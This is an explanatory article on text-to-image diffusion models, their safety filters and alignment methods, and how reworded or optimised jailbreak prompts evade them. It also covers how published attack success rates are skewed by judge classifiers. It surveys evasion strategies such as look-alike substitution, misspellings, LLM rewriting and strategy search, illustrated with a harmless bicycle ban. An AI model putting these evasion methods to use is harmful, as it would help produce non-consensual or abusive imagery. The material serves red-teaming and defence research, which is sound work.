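# Robustness of text-to-image diffusion models to adversarial prompt rewriting and jailbreaks

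## How a prompt becomes an image, and where safety measures act

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Most models that anyone can download are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. A model that can draw harmless objects can often also draw mutilated or naked bodies. To stop it from producing pictures they prohibit, developers filter the training data, change the model itself, and use classifiers to check prompts and generated pictures.

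A jailbreak is a prompt designed to obtain a prohibited image despite safety measures. Some jailbreaks come from a computer search over words and word pieces, and many of these are unreadable. A semantic attack rewords a harmful request in fluent language while keeping its meaning. How well a safety measure resists such rewording depends on what it inspects or alters, and therefore on where it acts between prompt and image.

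### From words to vectors

Some systems rewrite the user's prompt before generating an image. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a prompt enhancer, a separate language model that expands a short request into a long, structured one. Given "a blue teapot on a windowsill at dusk", it might add a glaze, a light source and a camera angle. To train the enhancer, the team, part of the Chinese company Alibaba, took detailed image descriptions, removed details such as lighting, texture and layout, rephrased the rest as casual speech, and trained the model to recover the original. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), the release note for a recent open model, lists a similar step for the company's hosted version. In such a system, a filter that checks only the user's text does not check the rewritten prompt that the image model uses.

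The text encoder then splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects both the token and the words around it. Early Stable Diffusion models used a single encoder, CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to give similar vectors to a picture and a caption that fits it. Stable Diffusion 3, described in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), combines two versions of CLIP with T5, a Google language model trained only on text. The researchers left all three encoders unchanged while training the image network. That network receives the prompt both as a single vector and as a table. The vector, 2,048 numbers from the CLIP models, holds only a rough summary of the prompt. The table has 154 rows, 77 from CLIP and 77 from T5, and keeps details such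 as the fact that the teapot, not the windowsill, is blue.

Newer models encode prompts with larger language models, or with vision-language models, which are trained on both images and text. FLUX.2 uses Mistral Small instead of CLIP, according to a University of Virginia *image generation guide*. NVIDIA (2026) names Qwen3-VL-4B as the encoder of FLUX 3 Image Klein, and Qwen-Image-2.0 uses an encoder from the same family. According to the Qwen Team, such encoders understand meaning better and follow instructions more precisely. An encoder that understands indirect descriptions well can presumably also understand indirect descriptions of forbidden subjects.

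### From noise to a picture

Denoising takes place on a compressed form of the picture, called the latent. In Stable Diffusion 3, an autoencoder (a pair of networks, one to compress pictures and one to restore them) turns a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into a grid of 128 by 128 cells with 16 numbers in each, a twelfth as many numbers as in the original.

To train the denoising network, developers take the latent of a real picture, x₀, and mix it with random noise, ε:

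zₜ = aₜx₀ + bₜε

The time t runs from 0, where the mixture is the clean latent, to 1, where it is pure noise, and aₜ and bₜ set the proportions in between. In the classic diffusion recipe the squares of aₜ and bₜ add up to 1, so the mixture travels along a curve, and the network learns to predict the noise that went in. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use rectified flow, where the path is a straight line:

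zₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

At t = 0.25, the mixture is three parts picture to one part noise. The latent changes along the line at a constant rate, ε − x₀, called the velocity. The network learns to predict the velocity from the noisy latent, the time and the prompt.

To draw the teapot, the program fills a latent with pure noise, runs the network to get a velocity, moves the latent a short way against it, and repeats until t reaches 0. One step would be enough if the paths were straight, but they bend because many different pictures could have produced the same noisy latent, and the network can only predict an average direction towards them. The base version of FLUX 3 Image Klein runs for 50 steps, and its distilled version, which the company trained to take bigger steps, runs for 16. The Qwen Team distilled a 40-step model to 4 steps with visually comparable results.

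Esser and colleagues compared 61 training recipes, and plain rectified flow, the straight-line method, ranked behind the older diffusion recipe, with an average rank of 5.67 against 2.88. It moved ahead, to 1.54, only when they trained it more often on the middle of the path, where the prediction is hardest. Strictly speaking, the newest models are flow models. *ConceptAttention* (2025), a study of the internals of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, calls them diffusion models "for convenience", as does most of the safety literature.

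A network with the prompt as one input among several may follow it only loosely, and guidance is the usual remedy. At each step the program runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and combines the two velocities:

v = v(empty) + s · [v(prompt) − v(empty)]

When the scale s is 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction. At 5, the highest value Esser and colleagues used in their comparison, it multiplies the difference the prompt made by five. For this to work, the network must also learn to draw without a prompt, so they blanked each of the three encoders at random in 46.4% of cases, which leaves all three blank about one time in ten. The term in brackets is in effect a direction toward "more teapot". Several safety methods use this arithmetic to push the image away from an unwanted concept.

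When t reaches 0, the autoencoder's decoder turns the latent into pixels. Different starting noise would have produced a different teapot. A harmful prompt can therefore fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. This complicates any attack success rate (the share of attempts that produce prohibited content).

### U-Net and diffusion transformer

For years the usual denoising network was the U-Net, a convolutional network that processes small neighbourhoods of the latent at several resolutions. Text enters it from the side, through cross-attention. At each attention layer, every location in the picture gets a set of weights over the tokens of the prompt and adds in a mix of their vectors in those proportions. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), in *SPQR*, a benchmark of safety methods, write the step as

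hₙ₊₁ = hₙ + AₙVₙ

where hₙ stands for the picture's features at layer n, Vₙ for values computed from the text vectors, and Aₙ for the weights. The location where the spout is forming might draw mostly on "teapot" and the area behind it on "dusk". Throughout, the encoder's output stays as it was; the picture changes and the text does not.

A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches and treats each patch as a token. For the teapot at 1,024 pixels, Stable Diffusion 3 has 4,096 image tokens, which it joins with the 154 text tokens in one sequence. Every token can draw on every other, so text and image tokens influence each other, and halfway through the network the vectors that started out as "blue teapot" already carry information about the picture. Stable Diffusion 3 has separate weights for text and image and combines the two only for attention. FLUX starts with blocks of this type,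 called double-stream, and then uses single-stream blocks, which apply the same weights to both kinds of token. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) place the binding of a concept to the picture in the double-stream blocks, and texture, layout and final rendering nearer the single-stream ones.

A transformer can also mix text and image through cross-attention. Esser and colleagues trained one that does, but their joint design beat it on all the measures they tracked. Later open models have mostly used the joint design.

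The best-known open U-Net models are Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 and the larger SDXL. Much of the safety research still uses these older models. Alam and colleagues, for example, set up every method in their benchmark on Stable Diffusion 1.5 first and tried only a subset on a transformer. Open diffusion transformers include Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2. Current ones include FLUX 3 Image Klein (5.6 billion parameters), Qwen-Image 2.1 (7 billion) and Krea 2 (12.9 billion). Black Forest Labs compiled these three parameter counts, which exclude the text encoder.

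### The harms at stake

Black Forest Labs prioritises two harms when it tests a model before release: intimate images of real people who did not consent, and sexual images of children. The filters on its hosted services also cover hate, violence and gore, and depictions of self-harm, according to the company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). Who can misuse a model, and how, depends on how the company distributes it. Anyone can download the weights of FLUX 3 Image Klein, which runs on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Anyone with a gaming computer can therefore leave out the filters, retrain the model, and keep the copy even if the developer later regrets the release. Licences and usage terms forbid much of this misuse, but the software does not enforce them. For example, Black Forest Labs' model card *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* rules out non-consensual intimate imagery and harassment. A hosted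 model stays on the company's servers. Black Forest Labs offers its newest FLUX model this way and provides the weights only to companies that license them (*Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image*, 2026). Ordinary users of a hosted service control the wording of the prompt and any pictures they upload, and the operator can watch for abuse and ban accounts. Attackers of a hosted service therefore rely mainly on rewording their prompts.

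### Six places to intervene

Developers can apply safety measures at six points between the training data and the finished image. The last column of the table matters only for open models.

| Measure | Where it acts | Alignment or surroundings | What the owner of a downloaded copy can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Before training | Neither, strictly | Train the missing material back in |
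| Prompt filter | Before the text encoder | Surroundings | Leave it out |
| Changed text encoder | Between prompt and vectors | Alignment | Put the original encoder back, if it is public |
| Changed weights | In the denoising network | Alignment | Retrain, with some data and computing power |
| Steering | In the activations, during denoising | Alignment | Leave it out |
| Image filter | After decoding | Surroundings | Leave it out |

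Nearly all developers filter their training data. Esser and colleagues used classifiers to remove sexually explicit pictures, and the Qwen Team did much the same in the first of its six data stages. Black Forest Labs removes several categories of nude and pornographic material, and works with the Internet Watch Foundation, a nonprofit that fights online abuse, to remove known abuse images of children. The weakness of filtering is that these models can combine things they rarely or never saw together in training. One sample from Esser and colleagues shows a crab made of cheese, and few photographs of one probably exist. A model can likewise assemble a prohibited picture from parts that were each innocent enough to pass the filter.

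A prompt filter is a classifier that blocks a request before generation starts. It takes little compute, but rewording targets it most directly because, as Xue and colleagues point out, it assumes that the risk is explicit in the text. An image filter checks the finished picture, so the prompt's wording affects it only through what the picture shows. Early releases of Stable Diffusion included an image filter called the Safety Checker. An image filter can only withhold a bad picture. Both filters are separate from the model, so even a perfect filter would not make the model itself less likely to generate prohibited images.

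Safety alignment means changing the generator itself, either its weights or its internal activations. The text encoder counts as part of the generator here because its vectors guide every denoising step. Alam and colleagues similarly divide existing methods into those that alter the text vectors before attention, those that weaken the attention between text and image, and those that update the model's parameters so that the change persists across prompts. The best-known approach of this kind is concept erasure, which edits the weights so that the model no longer draws a chosen concept. Steering adjusts activations while the image forms and leaves the weights unchanged, as Xue and colleagues do in FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Steering counts as alignment under this definition, but anyone running a downloaded copy of the model can omit it as easily as a filter.

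Data filtering fits neither label well. It shapes what the generator learns and does not correct a generator that already exists.

Papers on image models also use "alignment" in a sense nearly opposite to safety alignment. When the Qwen Team aligns its model with human preferences, the rewards concern beauty, plausible portraits, consistent editing and fidelity to the request, and one explicitly penalises pictures that omit what the user specified. None of the listed rewards concerns safety. Fidelity and safety don't conflict when a prompt asks for a teapot, but they do when it asks for something harmful, because fidelity then means producing the image that safety alignment is meant to prevent.

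Developers also train models for safety. Black Forest Labs fine-tuned its FLUX.2 models in several rounds to suppress sexual images of real people and of children. An outside firm, Cinder, attacked successive versions with prompts that used indirect language and innocent-looking contexts, and human labellers judged the results. The company reports 77 to 98 percent fewer vulnerabilities than in earlier checkpoints. Its published comparison with rival models gives only rates relative to the worst of them, so readers cannot work out how often a persistent attacker would succeed. The tests also did not cover copies fine-tuned after release, the form in which an open model is most exposed.

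## How a reworded prompt can keep its harmful meaning

A reworded request counts as a successful attack only if it gets past the safety measures and still produces the forbidden picture. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, a paper on attacking image generators, put this as three conditions. Let p be the original, prohibited request, p′ the reworded one, and M(p′) the image that the model makes from it. The attack succeeds if

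C(p′, M(p′)) = 1 (evasion)

f(M(p′), p) ≥ τ₁ (similarity)

S(M(p′)) ≥ τ₂ (harmfulness)

C stands for all the filters together and equals 1 when they let both the prompt and the image through. The function f scores how well the image matches the original request, S scores how harmful the image is, and the researchers choose the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂. Safety alignment has no separate symbol because it works through M. An aligned model may generate a tamer image from p′, in which case the attack evades the filters but fails on similarity or harmfulness.

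*JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and filters, splits C into a prompt checker and an image checker. It keeps both separate from the judge, the person or classifier that decides for the experiment whether an image is prohibited. To beat a system with an image filter, an attacker needs an image that the filter passes as safe and the judge counts as harmful. If the filter and the judge were the same classifier with the same threshold, no attack could succeed. Every recorded success against an image filter is therefore a case where the filter and the judge disagree, and sometimes the judge is wrong.

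*DREAM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the true verdict on whether an image is harmful as unobservable, because it depends on context, culture and the viewer, and uses a score and a threshold instead. The paper is about red teaming, in which developers look for weaknesses in their own system. Its definition has no similarity condition, so any prompt that yields a harmful image counts, whatever its author intended. A jailbreak in the narrower sense starts from a particular request that the system refuses.

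### Why the conditions conflict

Naming something is the surest way to get a picture of it, but the name is also what a prompt filter is most likely to recognise. Wording further from the name is harder for the filter to catch, but also harder for the model to interpret. For example, "a thing people ride to work" will pass a filter against bicycles, but the model may well draw a bus. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *GenBreak*, found that some earlier attacks produced very harmful images from prompts that filters easily block, while others got past the filters without producing real harm.

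An image can also meet just one of the two thresholds, τ₁ for similarity and τ₂ for harmfulness. Suppose the original request is for a boy on a bicycle in front of a bakery, and the model draws only the boy and the bakery. The picture matches most of the request, so it may meet τ₁, but it contains nothing forbidden. A harmful picture of a quite different scene would meet τ₂ without showing what the attacker asked for.

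Searching for a prompt that meets all three conditions takes a lot of computation. The number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length, and testing each one means generating an image. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Early automated attacks therefore optimised a proxy, such as the similarity between the new prompt and the forbidden concept. Zheng and colleagues point out that a prompt can score well on the proxy and still be blocked by a filter, or pass the filter and produce a harmless image.

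### The meaning of the sentence and the meaning of the picture

The three conditions use f to compare the new image with the original prompt, but none of them compares the two prompts. A rewrite may therefore change the prompt's meaning, as long as it produces much the same image.

*Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models* (2024) proposes replacing a forbidden phrase with one that describes something that looks similar to people but has a different meaning as text. Eggs and white table-tennis balls are a harmless example. The words are barely related, but most people would mistake the balls for eggs in a photograph of a nest. A classifier that compares the words would not detect eggs in "a nest holding three white table-tennis balls".

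People can find such prompts without automated search. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest for prompts that seem safe but produce unsafe images, in which 88 people submitted entries in the first round. Participants also rewrote each prompt to describe the harm in the picture openly, so the dataset records both the prompt as typed and the harm a person saw in the image. Professional raters then judged text and image separately. On test items with answers set by the organisers, the raters averaged 92 percent accuracy on images and 82 percent on text. The organisers attributed the gap to text safety being more subjective, which suggests that filtering prompts is a less well-defined task than filtering images.

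The intention behind a prompt is even harder to infer. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the contest, sorts participants' methods into seven strategies. Coded language and visual similarity appear mostly in prompts written to get around a filter. The other five can also appear in ordinary use: vagueness, double meanings, negation, and references to particular places or groups of people. Vagueness was the most common. Negation can produce an image that shows the opposite of what the prompt describes. For example, models often respond to "a street without bicycles" with a street full of bicycles.

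A reworded prompt can also keep its meaning in the vectors that the text encoder passes to the denoising network. *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022) showed that invented words can reliably evoke specific visual concepts. Such a word means nothing to a human reader, but if its vectors are close enough to those of a real word, the denoising network receives nearly the same input as it would from the real word.

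### A stricter definition of a semantic attack

The term "semantic attack" loosely means any fluent rewording that keeps the harmful meaning. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) define it more strictly in *Breaking the Assumptions*, a study of defences for language models. They require the prompt to be fluent, with a perplexity in the range of ordinary text, and to contain no compact group of tokens whose removal would make it harmless.

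Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens and P is the probability the language model assigns to each token given the preceding ones. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's average uncertainty per token equals that of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Pratap and colleagues cite a measurement in which nearly 90 percent of the strings from one well-known token-level attack on language models had a perplexity above 1,000.

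Some defences depend on the removal test. One deletes stretches of text from the end of a prompt and checks what remains, in order to remove any adversarial suffix and expose the plain request. If the harmful idea is spread across the whole prompt, the defence has no suffix to remove.

The fluency test works less well for image models than for chatbots. People often write image prompts as strings of keywords, so an ordinary prompt can be as improbable under a language model as an attack is. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of harmful image prompts, reports a perplexity of 2,587 for I2P, an older benchmark of prompts collected from a website where users share them. Its own prompts, which a language model polished, have a perplexity of 86. Perplexity depends on the language model that computes it, so these figures can't be compared directly with the threshold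 of 1,000. Still, a filter that blocked every high-perplexity prompt would probably reject prompts from many ordinary users.

The removal test also applies here, and fluent prompts can pass or fail it. The nest prompt is fluent but fails because, without "three white table-tennis balls", it describes an empty nest. A description that spreads its clues across the whole sentence can pass.

### Families of attack

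The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) classifies these attacks by the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge of the system, and the size of the change, from single characters to whole sentences. The attacker's knowledge matters most in practice. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute how a small change to the prompt would alter the result. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send prompts and see what comes back. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) criticises earlier attacks for ignoring the differences between a refusal, a block and a sanitised picture, each of which reveals something about the defence.

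| Family | What the attacker varies | Usual access | Typical prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised tokens | Words and word pieces | Weights or text encoder; sometimes queries only | Often unreadable |
| Look-alikes | The phrase for the forbidden thing | Queries | Fluent, with a local change |
| Rewriting by a language model | The whole sentence | Queries | Fluent |
| Search over strategies or distributions | A way of producing many prompts | Queries, often thousands | Varies with the method |

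Most early attacks used optimised tokens, and nearly all were tested on U-Net versions of Stable Diffusion. SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion try to get past filters. SneakyPrompt replaces sensitive words by trial and error and needs only to query the model, while MMA-Diffusion uses the model's internals to assemble a whole string of tokens. Ring-A-Bell, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk try to bring back a concept that developers have erased from a model. As a reference, Ring-A-Bell uses a representation of the concept in the text encoder, P4D uses an unedited copy of the model, and UnlearnDiffAtk uses an existing image.

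An attack on a filter has to hide its subject, but the survey by Zhang and colleagues notes that an attack on an erased model doesn't need to when no text filter checks the prompt. High success against erasure alone is therefore weak evidence that the same prompts would work on a hosted service. Except for a handful of methods that used language models, every attack of this kind in the survey produced ungrammatical prompts, which a grammar checker could catch.

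Look-alike attacks rely on an ambiguous picture. People with no technical knowledge can write them. A language model can also suggest the substitutes, so this family overlaps with the next.

Language models can rewrite prompts fluently by using metaphor, indirect description or a change of context. *Reason2Attack* (2025) contrasts this approach with token-level attacks, which use meaningless strings called pseudowords that are hard to construct without expertise in AI. Rewriting with a language model requires less expertise, but the language model has no access to the internals of the image model or its filters, so it often needs many queries to find a prompt that works.

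The most recent methods optimize how prompts are generated instead of optimizing each prompt separately. In *DREAM*, Li and colleagues train a generator to produce the whole range of prompts on which a system fails, with variety as an explicit goal. *JANUS* likewise adjusts a distribution of prompts according to the system's responses. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) search over strategies, which are general plain-language instructions for turning a scene into a prompt. The search starts from a few one-sentence scenes and requires only query access to the system.

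Kharlapenko and colleagues search for strategies rather than individual prompts, partly because of what they saw in an earlier method. Its successful prompts mostly repeated or recombined fragments of the human-written examples it had started from, and when the team swapped in simpler examples, the method found no real violations. A strategy can also be reused on new scenes, and a developer cannot remove it by blocking one prompt. The team counts only images that people confirm as violations, since a prompt that gets past a filter may have produced nothing objectionable. It withheld its strategies and final prompts because of the risk of misuse.

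### A forbidden bicycle

Suppose a developer tries to stop an image model from drawing bicycles, but four users want one anyway. The first types "bicycle", and the second misspells it as "bycicle". The third describes "two thin wheels in line, joined by a metal frame with a saddle, pedals and handlebars". The fourth writes a scene in which "a courier coasts downhill with her feet still, one trouser leg tucked into a sock, ringing a bell at the corner".

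The description and the scene both pass the removal test, because a reader still pictures a bicycle when the text leaves out the saddle or the sock. "The Tour de France passes through a village" would fail it, because only the name of the race brings a bicycle to mind.

The ban is imaginary, so the table gives expectations, based on how each measure works and on experiments with harmful prompts.

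| Prompt | Word list | Text classifier | Altered encoder | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain word | Match | Flags it | Suppresses the concept | Flags a clear bicycle |
| Misspelling | No match, unless listed | Probably flags it | Probably suppresses it | The same, if the model draws one |
| Description | No match | Uncertain | Leaves most of the parts | The same |
| Scene | No match | Probably passes it | Leaves most of the scene | The same, if the bicycle is in view |

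A word-list filter checks a prompt for listed strings of letters. Its developer can add common misspellings, but adding "pedals" and "saddle" would also block harmless prompts about pianos and horses. Lists vary widely in quality. A general list that Jin and colleagues tested caught only about 16 percent of harmful and adversarial prompts, but one that the *T2I-RiskyPrompt* team built for its own categories was the best single filter in their comparison when no attack was used.

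**The text classifier** works on a numerical representation of the sentence, so a changed spelling may not fool it. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Zhang and colleagues found that MMA-Diffusion's meaningless strings often got past their word list but did worst against a text classifier, because the strings still resembled harmful text in that representation. Fluent rewrites by language models, especially metaphorical ones, got past the classifier. By analogy, it should flag "bycicle" and have trouble with the courier. The description falls between the two, and whether the classifier flags it would depend on whether the training data contained anything similar.

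Misspelling can also work against the attacker, because the encoder splits an unfamiliar word into different pieces. The 2024 survey cites experiments in which typos, or five random characters added to a prompt, changed the picture's content. For example, "bycicle" may pass the word list but produce something other than a bicycle, which fails the similarity condition.

**The altered encoder** gives no verdict. It changes the vectors so that "bicycle" no longer leads to a bicycle. One simple method finds the directions that words for the concept have in common, collects them as the columns of a matrix U (at right angles to each other and of length 1), and removes them from every prompt vector h:

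h′ = h − UUᵀh

How much this removes depends on the share of h that lies along those directions, ‖Uᵀh‖² / ‖h‖². This ratio should be high for the plain word but may be low for the description, since wheels, frames and saddles also appear in other contexts. The image network can then put the parts back together.

Removing more directions would catch more descriptions but also damage more innocent prompts. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) measured this conflict for real harms, using 30 unsafe terms in each of seven categories. A single category spread over roughly 22 independent directions and all seven together over about 187, so no small set of directions covers them. Directions fitted on six categories covered the seventh far less well than those six, even as the researchers added more directions.

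Park and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to separate unsafe terms from harmless ones. It recognised 94.5 percent of unsafe terms it had not seen, but wrongly flagged 27 percent of harmless terms from neighbouring subjects such as combat sports and medical emergencies, compared with 3.4 percent of other harmless terms. Removing the unsafe directions also distorted the neighbouring terms more than the others. If the concept being removed were bicycles, the neighbours would be tricycles, motorcycles and wheelchairs. The study measured distances between vectors, and an encoder that a developer has retrained may behave differently from one with directions removed. But unsafe terms would still be hard to separate from their neighbours, and the same trends appeared in T5 and a larger version of CLIP.

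The image classifier should flag all four users' pictures if they show the same clear bicycle. But the prompt also sets the style, angle and surroundings, so the courier's bicycle might be half out of the frame or a few strokes in a watercolour.

Recognising a harm in an image is also harder than recognising a word for it. On plain harmful prompts, both image filters in the *T2I-RiskyPrompt* comparison let more through than either text filter. One was good at detecting pornography and weak on almost everything else, and the other showed roughly the opposite pattern. When Zhang and colleagues added five attack methods, all five had high success rates against the image filters. A harmless picture can also become offensive when combined with a harmless caption inside it, and a classifier that looks only for forbidden objects will miss this kind of harm.

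## How attack success is measured, and why reported rates disagree

Most published attack success rates are based on the output of an image classifier, often one that is also used as a safety filter. The rate also depends on what researchers count as a success, how many images they generate from each prompt, and which prompts they start with. Two papers can therefore report very different rates for the same attack without either being wrong.

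### Counting images and counting prompts

Suppose a researcher has N prompts and generates K images from each. Let bᵢₖ be 1 if the judge counts image k from prompt i as prohibited, and 0 otherwise. Xue and colleagues report two rates:

R(image) = (1/NK) Σᵢ Σₖ bᵢₖ

R(prompt) = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₖ bᵢₖ

The image-level attack success rate (ASR), R(image), is the share of all images that are prohibited. It measures how often a user who tries a prompt once would succeed. The prompt-level ASR, R(prompt), is the share of prompts that gave at least one prohibited image, so it measures how often a user willing to try each prompt K times would succeed.

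Xue and colleagues generated ten images from each prompt in I2P, a benchmark of 4,703 prompts in seven harm categories. For the same set of images from FLUX.1 Dev without added safety measures, the image-level attack success rate (ASR) was 24.74 percent and the prompt-level ASR was 53.97 percent.

The gap might look like what ten tries would produce by luck, but luck would produce a much larger one. If every image had an independent 24.74 percent chance of being prohibited, the share of prompts with at least one such image would be

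1 − (1 − 0.2474)¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

The actual share of prompts with at least one image that counted as prohibited was 54 percent, so the failures cluster on certain prompts. Those prompts averaged 4.6 prohibited images out of ten. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large shows the same pattern at a higher level, with 45.71 percent of images counted as prohibited and at least one such image for 77.79 percent of prompts. If the images were independent draws, the share of prompts would have been 99.8 percent.

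In the imaginary ban on bicycles, if a quarter of prompts always produce a bicycle and the rest never do, the image-level and prompt-level rates are both 25 percent, however many images the researcher makes. If every prompt produces a bicycle a quarter of the time, the image-level rate is still 25 percent, but the prompt-level rate is 94 percent with ten images per prompt. Real models fall between these two cases. When failures are concentrated in certain prompts, an attacker gains more by changing a prompt than by repeating it, which is one reason rewording matters.

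A defence can lower one rate while raising the other. Xue and colleagues adapted SAeUron, an existing safety method, to FLUX.1 Dev for comparison. The image-level rate fell from 24.74 to 21.02 percent, while the prompt-level rate rose from 53.97 to 57.31 percent, because the model produced fewer prohibited images but did so for more prompts. A paper that reported only one rate could present SAeUron as a modest success or as a failure, depending on which rate it used.

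Language models behave similarly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 100 harmful requests to a language model at different temperatures, the setting that controls randomness. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the chances of success for individual requests changed a great deal. Temperature can therefore change a best-of-many success rate even when the average single-attempt rate stays the same.

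### How good the judges are

Four automatic judges appear repeatedly in this literature. NudeNet is an open-source network that detects nudity. Q16 and CLIP-NSFW both classify CLIP's numerical representation of an image. Q16 looks for inappropriate content in general, while CLIP-NSFW looks mainly for sexual content. InternVL2 is an open vision-language model that researchers prompt to decide whether an image breaks a rule.

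Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's:

precision = (violations the judge flagged) / (all images the judge flagged)

recall = (violations the judge flagged) / (all violations)

Low precision inflates an attack success rate, and low recall deflates it.

In September 2026 Kharlapenko and colleagues published such a test in their work on *RISE*. They labelled about 1,300 images, most of them from commercial services, as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and counted only the explicit ones. They compared the usual judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google vision-language model, which scored each image from 0 to 1 against written criteria. A score of 0.7 or more counted as a violation. The table gives precision and then recall for nudity, in percent.

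| Service | Violations / images | Gemini | CLIP-NSFW | InternVL2 | NudeNet | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo.ai | 137 / 258 | 87, 76 | 70, 95 | 70, 83 | 88, 55 | 58, 87 |
| DALL·E 3 | 53 / 189 | 67, 70 | 25, 11 | 35, 79 | 67, 8 | 27, 57 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 26 / 164 | 51, 73 | 23, 27 | 19, 88 | 60, 12 | 16, 81 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 21 / 64 | 68, 71 | 63, 57 | 33, 95 | 71, 24 | 80, 19 |
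| Nano Banana 2 | 22 / 87 | 56, 91 | 28, 77 | 29, 95 | 17, 5 | 22, 9 |

On DALL·E 3, NudeNet detected about 4 of the 53 violations. InternVL2 detected about 42, but it flagged roughly 120 images in total, so about 78 of the images it counted as successful attacks were harmless or borderline. An attack could therefore look nearly useless when scored with NudeNet but like a serious breach when the same images are scored with InternVL2.

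The choice of judge matters even more for content other than nudity. People marked 40 images from GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 as graphic violence. NudeNet, a nudity detector, found none of them. Q16 found all 40, but it flagged most images overall, about 71 of 79 from GPT-Image-2 and 87 of 104 from Nano Banana 2.

All the judges look better on Leonardo.ai, partly because more than half of the labelled images there were violations. Precision depends on how common violations are. If π is the true share of prohibited images, r the judge's recall and f its false alarm rate (the share of acceptable images it flags), then

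measured rate = r·π + f·(1 − π)

Jin and colleagues give realistic error rates from tests of image classifiers on 11,439 human-labelled pictures. GPT-4o did best, with a recall of 86.4 percent and a false alarm rate of 2.9 percent. With such a judge, false alarms make up more of the reported attack success rate as the system gets safer. If half of all images are prohibited, the reported rate is 45 percent, and 97 percent of the flags are right. If only 3 percent are prohibited, the reported rate is 5.4 percent, and more than half of the flags are wrong. Even a perfectly safe system would have a reported rate of 2.9 percent.

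Prompt-level counting magnifies the problem, because one false alarm among ten images makes the whole prompt count as a success. Jin and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 6.35 percent for Q16. If those mistakes were independent, 48 percent of harmless prompts would count as successful attacks after ten images. The real share is presumably lower, because images from one prompt resemble each other, so the mistakes cluster. Still, it is hard to say how much of FLUX.1 Dev's 53.97 percent is genuine. Xue and colleagues counted an image as prohibited if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it, so a false alarm from either classifier was enough. The reported rate could also be too low, because Q16 missed 59 percent of the harmful images in the test by Jin and colleagues.

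### How earlier claims fared

Two methods had reported high success on DALL·E 3, the OpenAI image model released in 2023. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration*, introduced FGPI, which uses a vision-language model to revise the prompt based on the generated image and the verdicts of automatic detectors. An attempt succeeds when the detectors rate the prompt as safe and the image as unsafe. Kharlapenko and colleagues quote FGPI's success rate on DALL·E 3 as 85.71 percent, and Xu and colleagues report a general success rate of over 90 percent within five rounds of revision. These rates allow for repeated attempts with feedback, so they are closer to prompt-level rates than to image-level ones.

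Cao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling*, reported an attack success rate of 31.33 percent for RPG-RT, which fine-tunes a language model on the target system's responses. They generated 30 images for each of ten prompts and used NudeNet as the judge, so the rate corresponds to 94 of 300 images. Because failures cluster by prompt, 300 images from ten prompts carry much less information than 300 images from 300 prompts. For example, three prompts that always worked and seven that never did would give a rate of 30 percent.

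Kharlapenko and colleagues ran versions of these methods and of Curiosity, an older method that also trains a prompt writer. They scored the outputs with the kind of judge each method normally uses, then with Gemini. The local testbed in the table is a FLUX.2 model behind OpenAI's moderation filters.

| Method and target | Success by the usual judge | Success by the calibrated judge |
|---|---|---|
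| Curiosity, local testbed | 100.0% (FalconsAI classifier) | 0.0% |
| FGPI-style, local testbed | 55 of 75 prompts, 73.3% (local judge) | 5 of 75 prompts, 6.7%; 2.9% of images |
| RPG-RT, DALL·E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts, 52% (NudeNet) | 3 of 990 images, 0.3% |

The RPG-RT row overstates the drop in attack success, because the 52 percent is a share of prompts and the 0.3 percent is a share of images. Three images can come from at most three prompts, so the comparable fall is from 52 percent to 9 percent or less, which is still large.

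In the calibration set, two thirds of NudeNet's flags on DALL·E 3 were correct. Seventeen successful prompts mean at least 17 flagged images, so at that precision about 11 should have been real violations, but Gemini found only three. This is probably because RPG-RT had trained against NudeNet. Optimising against a judge means searching for images that it flags, and where real violations are rare, harmless images that it flags by mistake are easier to find. A judge's precision on one set of images is therefore a poor guide to its precision on images optimised to be flagged.

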